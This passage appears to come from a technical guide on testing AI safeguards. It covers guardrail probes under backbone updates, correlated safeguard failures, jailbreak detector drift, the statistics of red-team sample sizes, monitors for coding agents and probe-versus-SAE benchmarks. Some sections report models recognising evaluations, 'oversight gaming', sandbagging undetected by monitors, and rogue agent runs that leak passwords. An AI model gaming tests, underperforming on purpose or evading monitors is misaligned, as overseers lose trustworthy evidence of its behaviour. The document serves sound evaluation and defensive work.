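Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then changed the underlying model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate the study app would produce about 2,100 false flags a day, and the counsellors would soon complain.

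A change in the other direction would be harder to notice. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. False flags almost disappeared too, so counsellors might have assumed that fewer harmful messages were coming in. Most of the large rises occurred when a chat-trained model replaced the raw model it came from, which is a bigger change than the company's. But in two of the four comparisons between successive releases of a chat model, as in the company's case, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by more than half.

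AUROC hardly moved in any of the 18 comparisons, so a team that re-checked only the probe's ranking would have found nothing wrong. To correct the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, this brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target without any new labels. It doesn't show how many harmful messages the probe now misses, so the company also has to re-score the self-harm messages that its counsellors have already labelled. If the probe still catches 80%, the claim holds at level 5, and another shadow run can restore it to 7. The company hosts the model itself, so it can do all of this before the switch.

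The risk to a probe depends on how the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports 2,520 tests of probes that stayed fixed while the model changed. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in ranking quality in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and computation, did so in only about 2%. A lighter re-test seems reasonable after quantisation, but it should still include the threshold. These figures cover only ranking, and Shire and Kim found that thresholds can fail while ranking holds.

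### How high a level a use needs

The level a team needs depends on how much harm an error would do and on whether something else would catch it. The retailer could use a level 6 probe to choose chats for a weekly quality review, because a miss would do little harm and ordinary code would still block improper payouts. A guard that is the only check on draft replies before they reach customers should be at level 8, because a promise it misses may bind the company.

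The self-harm probe is a harder case because someone could die if it misses a message. At level 7 the company can reasonably add the probe to whatever its counsellors already do. It shouldn't have them read fewer messages because of the probe, even at level 9, since the probe can miss one message in five and still meet the claim.

These cut-offs are judgement calls, and a hospital might set them higher. A second safeguard also helps a technique reach level 8, because the team has to let the technique enforce decisions before they can show that it meets its limits. The first weeks of enforcement are much safer with another check running.

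### Safeguards that fail together

A second safeguard justifies a lower level only if it catches what the first one misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates this with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique would.

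Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to add to current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The last two are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns in a model's activations, is vulnerable to only two.

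This analysis rests on argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They leave out monitoring, so it doesn't cover the guards and probes that an outside team would combine. It is useful to such a team mainly as a reason to ask what two safeguards have in common.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Two LLM judges (language models prompted to approve or reject each action) each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When Yang paired one of the judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4% alone, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

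The developers of those rules had already used some of the test cases to improve them, which makes the result look better than it should. The rules missed more than half of a separate set of actions that they did not target, and their failures there overlapped more with the judges' failures. Also, nobody in the study was adapting to the safeguards. The difference between the two pairs is still large enough to matter to a team that plans to back up one language model with another.

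Yang also found that improving one safeguard may not improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing the judges had missed. A team should therefore run both safeguards on the same labelled violations and count the ones that both miss. This is difficult when a safeguard rarely fails. In one test in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard blocked 96% of attacks, which left too few failures for a useful comparison with the other defences. A team in that position can't assume that the safeguards fail independently, and might do better to choose a backup that works differently. For the study app, this could be a button that lets students ask for a counsellor, which doesn't depend on how any model classifies a message.

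### What one number hides

A single level can hide large differences between techniques, an objection that led Browne and Bailey to set separate minimum standards. Two guards at level 7 could differ greatly in cost, or in how often they block people writing in a second language. Including error rates in the claim solves part of this problem, because a guard that misses too much fails the claim however well it does in other respects.

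The rest of the objection is sound. The level doesn't show whether the company may lawfully read students' messages or whether enough counsellors are on duty at night. A team must meet these conditions separately, whatever the level, just as the retailer needs someone to read the flags. A bare "level 7" would also be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the probe, so a useful rating includes the exact claim, the model version and the date of the last test.

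### When attackers change their methods

Levels 7 to 9 reward time in operation, which is poor evidence that a technique will hold up when people keep inventing new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector can go out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training) and 19,650 ordinary requests, all from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so this decline came from general changes in jailbreaks. Attackers targeting that detector would probably have got more jailbreaks past it.

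The detector's own logs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a missed attack produces no flag. The rule about changes in traffic therefore works only if the team looks for changes. Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests, this reduced misses from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails against completely new kinds of attack. If a team retrains weekly, the rating should cover its whole procedure, including the retraining and the tests that follow, so that a routine update doesn't return the claim to level 5.

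The date of the last serious attempt to defeat a safeguard matters more for a claim about attackers than how long the safeguard has been in service. Level 9 requires re-testing for this reason, and an organisation that stops re-testing no longer counts towards it. No study has established the right interval, but Piet and colleagues' detector got noticeably worse within months, so yearly testing is probably too infrequent for a claim about jailbreaks.

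## What a test of a given size can show

A re-test is useful only if it is large enough to detect the failures that worry the team. In the retailer's first check, the guard caught eight of ten improper refund promises. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the guard's recall would run from about 44% to 97%, so the guard might catch nearly every such promise or miss more than half of them. The engineers could have worked out beforehand that ten violations would leave this much doubt. This calculation can't raise a claim's readiness level, because somebody still has to run the test, but it shows when a planned test is too small to support the claim.

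### When nothing fails

Suppose testers send the support agent n messages, and each message has the same chance p of producing an improper promise, regardless of the others. One message passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5%, which gives 95% confidence:

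(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the testers need 299 clean trials. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, n ≈ 3/p is a good shortcut for small rates. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 299 trials about once in 20 attempts, not that the agent is 95% likely to be safe.

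At a service that handles a million messages a month, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a month. After 299 trials without a failure, the true number could still be anything below that. A company that could tolerate ten failures a month would need a rate of one in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Few outside teams could pay people to judge that many replies.

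A test that allows for one failure can still rule out a failure rate of 1%, but it needs 473 trials, more than a test that allows for none. Testers have to choose the number of trials before they start, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks acceptable will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

### What a clean result is worth

The zero-failure bound shows which rates a team can exclude, but not how far a clean result should change its opinion of the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possibilities: an unsafe system with harm rate pᵤ, and an acceptable one with a lower rate pₛ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the unsafe system divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

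ratio = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. The testers multiply their odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio to get their updated odds. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one because safety reports most often advertise a 50% reduction. The table applies her formula to a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. The last column assumes even odds before the test.

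| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Chance that an unsafe system passes all 520 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "unsafe" after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% |

At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result is strong evidence. At 0.1%, an unsafe system would pass more often than not, so passing barely changes the odds. The comparison with half the unsafe rate is demanding, but the evidence at 0.1% would still be weak if the comparison were with a system that never fails, because the ratio would be only 0.59.

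Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials a team needs to bring the ratio down to a chosen value, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]

To cut the odds of "unsafe" to a tenth, a team needs 458 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 4,602 at 0.1%. Kaur sets τ according to how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds before the test are O, then τ should be 1/(L × O). If the release would be 100 times as bad and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. The team would then need 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

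Every team has some largest number of trials, N, that it can afford. With the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, the lowest unsafe rate about which a clean result can give the chosen amount of evidence is roughly

pₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln τ / (0.5 × N)

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and requires only that a clean result halve the odds, which puts the limit at about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Below that rate, she argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. The limit is much higher for an outside team. If the retailer can run 2,000 test conversations and wants a clean result to cut the odds to a tenth, the limit is about 0.23%, or roughly one failure in 430. A clean test of that size can't provide that much evidence about rarer failures.

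Kaur also calculates that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour the acceptable system, because testers would expect about five failures from the unsafe system and two or three from the acceptable one, so even one failure is fewer than expected. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a single failure points towards the unsafe system and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. These calculations don't matter for the lawyers' original word, "never", because one improper promise that testers can reproduce is enough to refute it.

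Comparing the safety of two models takes more prompts than estimating an upper limit on one model's harm rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, Kaur estimates that a benchmark of AdvBench's size (520 prompts) has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. To get an 80% chance, a team would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. A retailer that switches suppliers because of a slightly better score on 520 prompts may well be reacting to noise.

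### Attacks that defeat every system

So far each trial has been one fixed prompt. Skilled testers instead run a campaign, adjusting each message based on the last reply. Kaur's formula also covers campaigns, with the harm rates replaced by the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, q₁, and against an acceptable one, q₀. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

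Suppose a campaign beats unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If it fails against the retailer's agent, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds of "unsafe" fall to a ninth. A team using fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If the campaign instead beats acceptable systems 85% of the time, the ratio for one failure is 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failures would then lower the odds to about 13% of their starting value, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign.

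If both success rates are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the result carries no information. For example, a tester might ask the agent to translate "you will get a full refund" into French, and a careless judge might count the translation as a promise. The trick would work on careful and careless agents alike, so neither a success nor a failure would help the retailer tell which kind it has. An attack success rate measured on unsafe systems gives only q₁, so it can't reveal this problem, even if rates from different tests can be compared.

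Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations. To measure q₁, a team needs a positive control, which is a system it already knows to be unsafe. The retailer could make one by removing the returns policy from the agent's instructions, then count how often the campaign succeeds. Measuring q₀ is harder because the team needs a system it already knows to be acceptable. If the retailer knows only an upper limit for q₀, it should use that limit, which understates the evidence rather than exaggerating it.

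When a tester spends an afternoon sending 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, the whole campaign also counts as one trial. For a second trial, another tester has to start afresh without seeing the first one's notes.

### Rare violations and false alarms

The guard's precision of 47% in the retailer's first check depended on a base rate of 10%, and violations in real traffic may be much rarer. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents, which run commands and change files. A run counted as rogue if the agent went beyond its task in a way that caused or risked harm, for instance by sending passwords to an outside address. The best monitor overall was an LLM judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, that checked each step before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs (its recall) and 5.6% of 108 clean ones (its false-positive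 rate).

With b as the base rate, the precision is

precision = (recall × b) / [recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)]

The table shows what the same monitor would do with 100,000 runs at two base rates.

| | 8.1% of runs are rogue | 0.1% of runs are rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue runs | 8,100 | 100 |
| Rogue runs caught | 7,727 | 95 |
| Clean runs wrongly flagged | 5,146 | 5,594 |
| Precision | 60% | 1.7% |

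In the second column, a reviewer would open about 60 flagged runs to find one that was really rogue.

The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a larger test set (639 of 7,935). Felicia and colleagues call this rate conservative because agents fail more often on several other safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so a company whose staff use a coding agent for routine work could easily have a much lower rate.

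Even the 60% is uncertain. The false-positive rate of 5.6% comes from about six false flags in 108 clean runs, and its 95% interval is roughly 2.6% to 11.6%. With recall held fixed, precision at the higher base rate could be anywhere from 42% to 77%. Each clean run had the same task as a rogue one, so the monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary work may be different. Language models generated all the runs, which Felicia and colleagues acknowledge are tidier than real production logs.

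A detector with high recall can also have bad timing. StepShield's set of 847 text-matching rules caught 86.1% of rogue runs but flagged 77.8% of clean ones. Only 23% of its detections came within the three steps after the agent first went wrong, about the same as flagging a step at random. The LLM judge made 89% of its detections within those three steps. Its timing score was perfect for three of the six kinds of violation, but the test had only about 18 rogue runs of each kind. By the zero-failure formula, 18 perfect results are compatible with a true rate of late or premature flags of about 15%.

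### Choosing the numbers before the test

A team can combine the two calculations in a short procedure:

1. Estimate the monthly traffic and the base rate, from a random sample of real items if possible.
2. Decide how many violations a month the business can tolerate, and derive the recall from that.
3. Take the number of flags that staff can review, subtract the expected real violations, and divide the rest by the number of acceptable items. The result is the highest affordable false-positive rate.
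4. Calculate separately how many violations and how many acceptable items the test needs.
5. Write down both sample sizes and the number of errors allowed, then run the test.

Suppose the retailer's agent sends 100,000 replies a month, and one in a thousand makes an improper promise. The business can tolerate 20 of these 100 promises reaching customers, so the guard needs a recall of 80%. Staff can read 600 flagged replies a month. If the guard catches all 100 violations, they can read only 500 false flags from the 99,900 acceptable replies, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. About one flag in six or seven would be real. That is tolerable if staff review replies after the customer has seen them. If the guard blocks replies automatically, it will withhold acceptable replies from 500 customers a month, and the retailer may want a lower false-positive rate.

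The smallest test that can show a false-positive rate below 0.5% uses 598 acceptable replies and allows no false flags. A guard with a true rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the retailer's limit, would still fail this test about 45% of the time. A test that uses about 1,260 replies and allows up to two false flags meets the same standard of proof, and the same guard would pass it about 87% of the time.

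Catching 14 violations out of 14 is enough to show recall above 80%, but a guard with a true recall of 90% would do that less than a quarter of the time. The same guard would have about an 88% chance of passing a test that allows up to 13 misses in 100 violations. At a rate of one violation per thousand replies, somebody would have to read about 100,000 real replies to collect 100 violations, so the engineers will probably write most of the examples themselves. Even if those examples are realistic, they can support the claim about recall only up to level 5.

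### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

Engineers who need 100 violations may write ten and phrase each one ten ways. Results within each group of ten will tend to agree, so the test will contain less information than its size suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 clean trials would then be equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and would rule out failure rates above roughly 3% instead of 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, and a statistician would model the groups directly.

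Published safety results don't always give readers enough detail to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to customers.

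A distribution shift can also invalidate the bound, because a clean result on one kind of message does not bound the failure rate on another unless the team can show that the two are related. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions, so these benchmarks are a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary customers will see a failure. The comparison is little evidence about attackers, whose messages may be much closer to the benchmarks.

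The judge, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of error that invalidate the calculation. If the judge recognises only half of all improper promises, 299 clean verdicts rule out a true failure rate of 2%, not 1%. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of acceptable replies as violations, and the base rate is one in a thousand, those mistakes will outnumber the real violations by ten to one. People should therefore re-read every supposed violation and a random sample of the replies that the judge passed before anyone uses the labels to measure recall.

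The agent must also behave in the test as it does with customers, and recent models make this doubtful. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a similar finding among the main points of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

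A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "verbalized metagaming" from "oversight gaming". In the first, the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In the second, it also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI looks for both in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers, so the counts leave out anything the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that such reasoning may not stay legible as training continues. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

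Adding more prompts doesn't solve this problem. An agent that always behaves well and one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will both pass every trial, so the likelihood ratio between them is still 1 after 299 trials. The retailer would learn more from a random sample of conversations in a small pilot with ordinary customers, with the payment check and a human reviewer limiting the damage from a bad promise.

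## Benchmark comparisons of probes and sparse autoencoders

Even a small pilot needs a detector, and a team that can read a model's activations can use either a linear probe or an SAE probe. Researchers have compared the two on the same data several times since 2025, and the linear probe has usually performed better.

This surprised some of the people who ran the tests. An SAE rebuilds activations only approximately, so its features carry less information than the activations themselves. But researchers had hoped that a probe using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns from its training data, and so would perform better on unfamiliar text.

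### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which ranged from easy ones, such as recognising the names of basketball players, to hard ones, such as telling whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and trained probes on the last token's activations at one layer. They tried five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest-neighbour matching, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

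With so many tasks, some SAE probe would probably score highest on at least one of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated an engineer who can't see the test data. For each task, the engineer tries the five ordinary methods, keeps the one with the best ranking score (AUROC) on a validation set, and records its AUROC on the test set. The engineer then repeats the process with SAE probes among the options. The difference between the two test scores measures the practical value of having SAE probes available.

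With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. The team had expected SAEs to help little in such easy conditions, so they also tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
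| Unequal classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed text | Altered test texts for eight tasks, for example by translating them | Worse than logistic regression |

Under the last two conditions, validation performance is a poor predictor of test performance, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

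An SAE probe can fail when the language of the text changes. In one translated task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A retailer that finds a feature labelled "promises of refunds" should check whether it also responds to such promises in other languages.

The choice of baseline also strongly affected the results. When every probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The team then let SAE probes use each feature's highest value across the text, and their win rate rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. But the raw-activation probes were still reading one token. After the team added a version that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work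 on SAE Probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they built a stronger alternative. A buyer who sees an impressive SAE demonstration should therefore ask what the supplier compared it with.

A commenter on that article objected that the team used the same layer for every task and chose it because the ordinary methods did best there on average. The commenter argued that if the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, even a perfect SAE would do worse than an ordinary probe, which could still combine many weak clues. One respondent accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made much difference, and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

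### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Both sets included jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that quote alarming text, for instance to ask for synonyms. None of the jailbreaks in the test set appeared in the training set.

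A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on new datasets. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the new datasets. Because the SAE had learned its features mostly from ordinary text, the team trained it further on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

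An SAE probe may perform worse because the SAE discards useful information or because the probe uses only a few of the features. To isolate the loss of information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which contain everything the SAE kept. The table shows how far this probe's score fell below that of a probe trained on the original activations.

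| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | New collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Both SAEs lost almost nothing on familiar prompts but more than 15 times as much on the new collections. Part of the problem is therefore in the SAEs themselves and would remain however many features the probe used. A team that tested only on familiar data would have missed it.

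These two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Google's published SAEs for versions of the same model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides a more independent check, since Fomin works for the security company Zenity and used different SAEs. He trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and tested them on datasets that were not used in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912, and probes on SAE features reached 0.838. The SAE features came from an earlier layer than the raw activations, but raw activations from that earlier layer worked about as well as those from the later one, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

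### Which hypothesis the tests refute

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied to Smith and colleagues that they had tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and had not really tested SAEs. That hypothesis could be false even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand. "Harmful intent", for instance, may depend on dozens of concepts and on the judgement of whoever labelled the data.

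Nanda answered that harmful intent is the sort of thing people want to detect, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes find it and SAEs don't. He added that this experiment was only one reason his team gave SAE research a lower priority. Attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, and the few successes seemed narrow.

Marks is right about what the 20-feature probes can show. His argument is weaker against the reconstruction test, which doesn't limit the number of features, and he accepts that poor reconstruction is a fault of SAEs themselves. He thinks a fairer experiment would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, asking a language model to rank eight features by relevance and then dropping the least relevant. This raised AUROC on the changed texts in two of three tasks,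 by 0.024 and 0.052, but changing the texts had lowered it by much more.

The dispute matters to interpretability researchers but hardly affects the retailer's choice of detector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the two cases by whether the user already knows the concept. A retailer that wants to detect refund promises has a known concept and labelled examples, and SAEs have mostly lost to simpler methods in that setting. Someone investigating why a classifier behaves oddly doesn't yet know what to look for, and an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues note that some newer results with known concepts favour SAEs, especially when cost matters.

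The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers results for and against SAEs. One favourable study of SAE classifiers compared them only with probes that read the last token, and Kantamneni and colleagues had shown how much a better baseline can shrink such an advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that the choice of baseline fully explains the favourable result, because the studies also differed in their data, classifiers and feature selection. For a known target, they advise starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations and giving any SAE the same number of labels. They see a stronger case for an SAE when a team wants to reuse its features for many questions or discover something new.

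### Whether better SAEs would change the result

Since the 2025 comparisons, researchers have found faults in how SAEs are trained and evaluated. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models in which a few activations are far larger than the rest. In the models' middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately gets an excellent overall score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

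Delisle and Tan repair the problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the remaining error by about a third. But when they fitted probes to 20 features from the repaired SAEs, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The Gemma models were also largely free of the problem, as were the published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. For both reasons, the 2025 results for detectors still hold.

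Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, identify a fault that matters more for detection. They generated artificial activations from known concepts and tested SAEs on new combinations of those concepts. The SAEs failed because many of the directions they had learned for the concepts were wrong. Replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that solves each input separately didn't help when it used the learned directions, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true ones.

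Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model. Still, when Barin-Pacela and colleagues combined the slower procedure with directions learned by an older method, the combination outperformed a common type of SAE on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it also outperformed a probe on raw activations. A future method related to SAEs might therefore make a good detector. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had compared eight SAE designs released over about two years and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

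### Linear probes on data from a new source

The near-perfect score that Smith and colleagues reported could overstate how well linear probes work on new datasets. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and ordinary messages. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when he mixed the datasets and held back some prompts from each for testing, but 0.912 when he held back a whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

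Much of this drop comes from how researchers assemble benchmarks. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, he had 17, and 11 of them each contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe can do well on such data by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that the prompts contained such clues. But the drop was also large when he looked only at datasets with both kinds of prompt, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't remove it.

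The results of Fomin and of Smith and colleagues are compatible. Smith and colleagues removed several formatting clues before training, and their new harmful prompts were still direct requests for harmful help. Fomin sometimes tested on a kind of attack that was rare in the training data. The evidence is better for the narrower claim "detects harmful requests" than for "detects malicious input".

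Linear probes may also fail for a theoretical reason. If a model represents many more concepts than it has activations, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can be nonlinear in the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe may then be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones. When Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini, they had difficulty with long inputs and conversations of many turns. A customer who bargains for an hour would produce both.

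*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from using probes to detect a model's mistakes. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by filler text and a question about one of the nouns. A probe predicts the right answer from the model's activations, and disagreement with the model's answer suggests a mistake. The team trained the probe once and then changed the vocabulary, the style of the filler or its amount. On all six models tested this way, the probe still detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.10 AUROC on average. With two changes at once, it kept an advantage on five of the six.

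The task is artificial and every answer is a single word, so the result is weak evidence about refund promises. A simpler method, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, did almost as well. Across 16 models under the original conditions, the probe beat it by only 0.025, a difference that could be chance. The simpler method needs no activations, so a team with grey-box access could use it.

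Fomin's procedure is easy to copy. The retailer's engineers could gather labelled replies from several sources, such as examples written by staff, examples generated by a language model and old chats with human agents. They would train on all but one source, test on the one left out, and repeat for each source. The lowest score is probably a better guide to the first week of service than the average over mixed data.

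### Using SAEs to find faults in training data

SAEs have a better record at showing what a probe has learned. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues listed the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the published scores don't reflect the SAE's most useful contribution.

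Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset meant to distinguish human writing from a chatbot's, a feature that responds to full stops had an AUROC of 0.82, because the chatbot texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, another feature kept responding to clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of those labels.

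In both cases the team could get the same result from logistic regression. For the full stops, they ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found the work considerably easier with an SAE, because public tools already display what each feature responds to. They also suspect that logistic regression would miss a clue that ranked only second or third in importance. Nobody seems to have timed engineers on the two methods, so the claim that SAEs save effort rests on the impressions of people who know SAEs very well.

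Fomin turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. He divides a feature's weight when one dataset is left out by its weight in the full classifier, and records the lowest ratio across all datasets. If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and falls to 0.2 without the office emails, its ratio is 0.1, which suggests that it mainly recognises office emails. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this sort. Giving less weight to features with low ratios can also improve the explanation for a flag.

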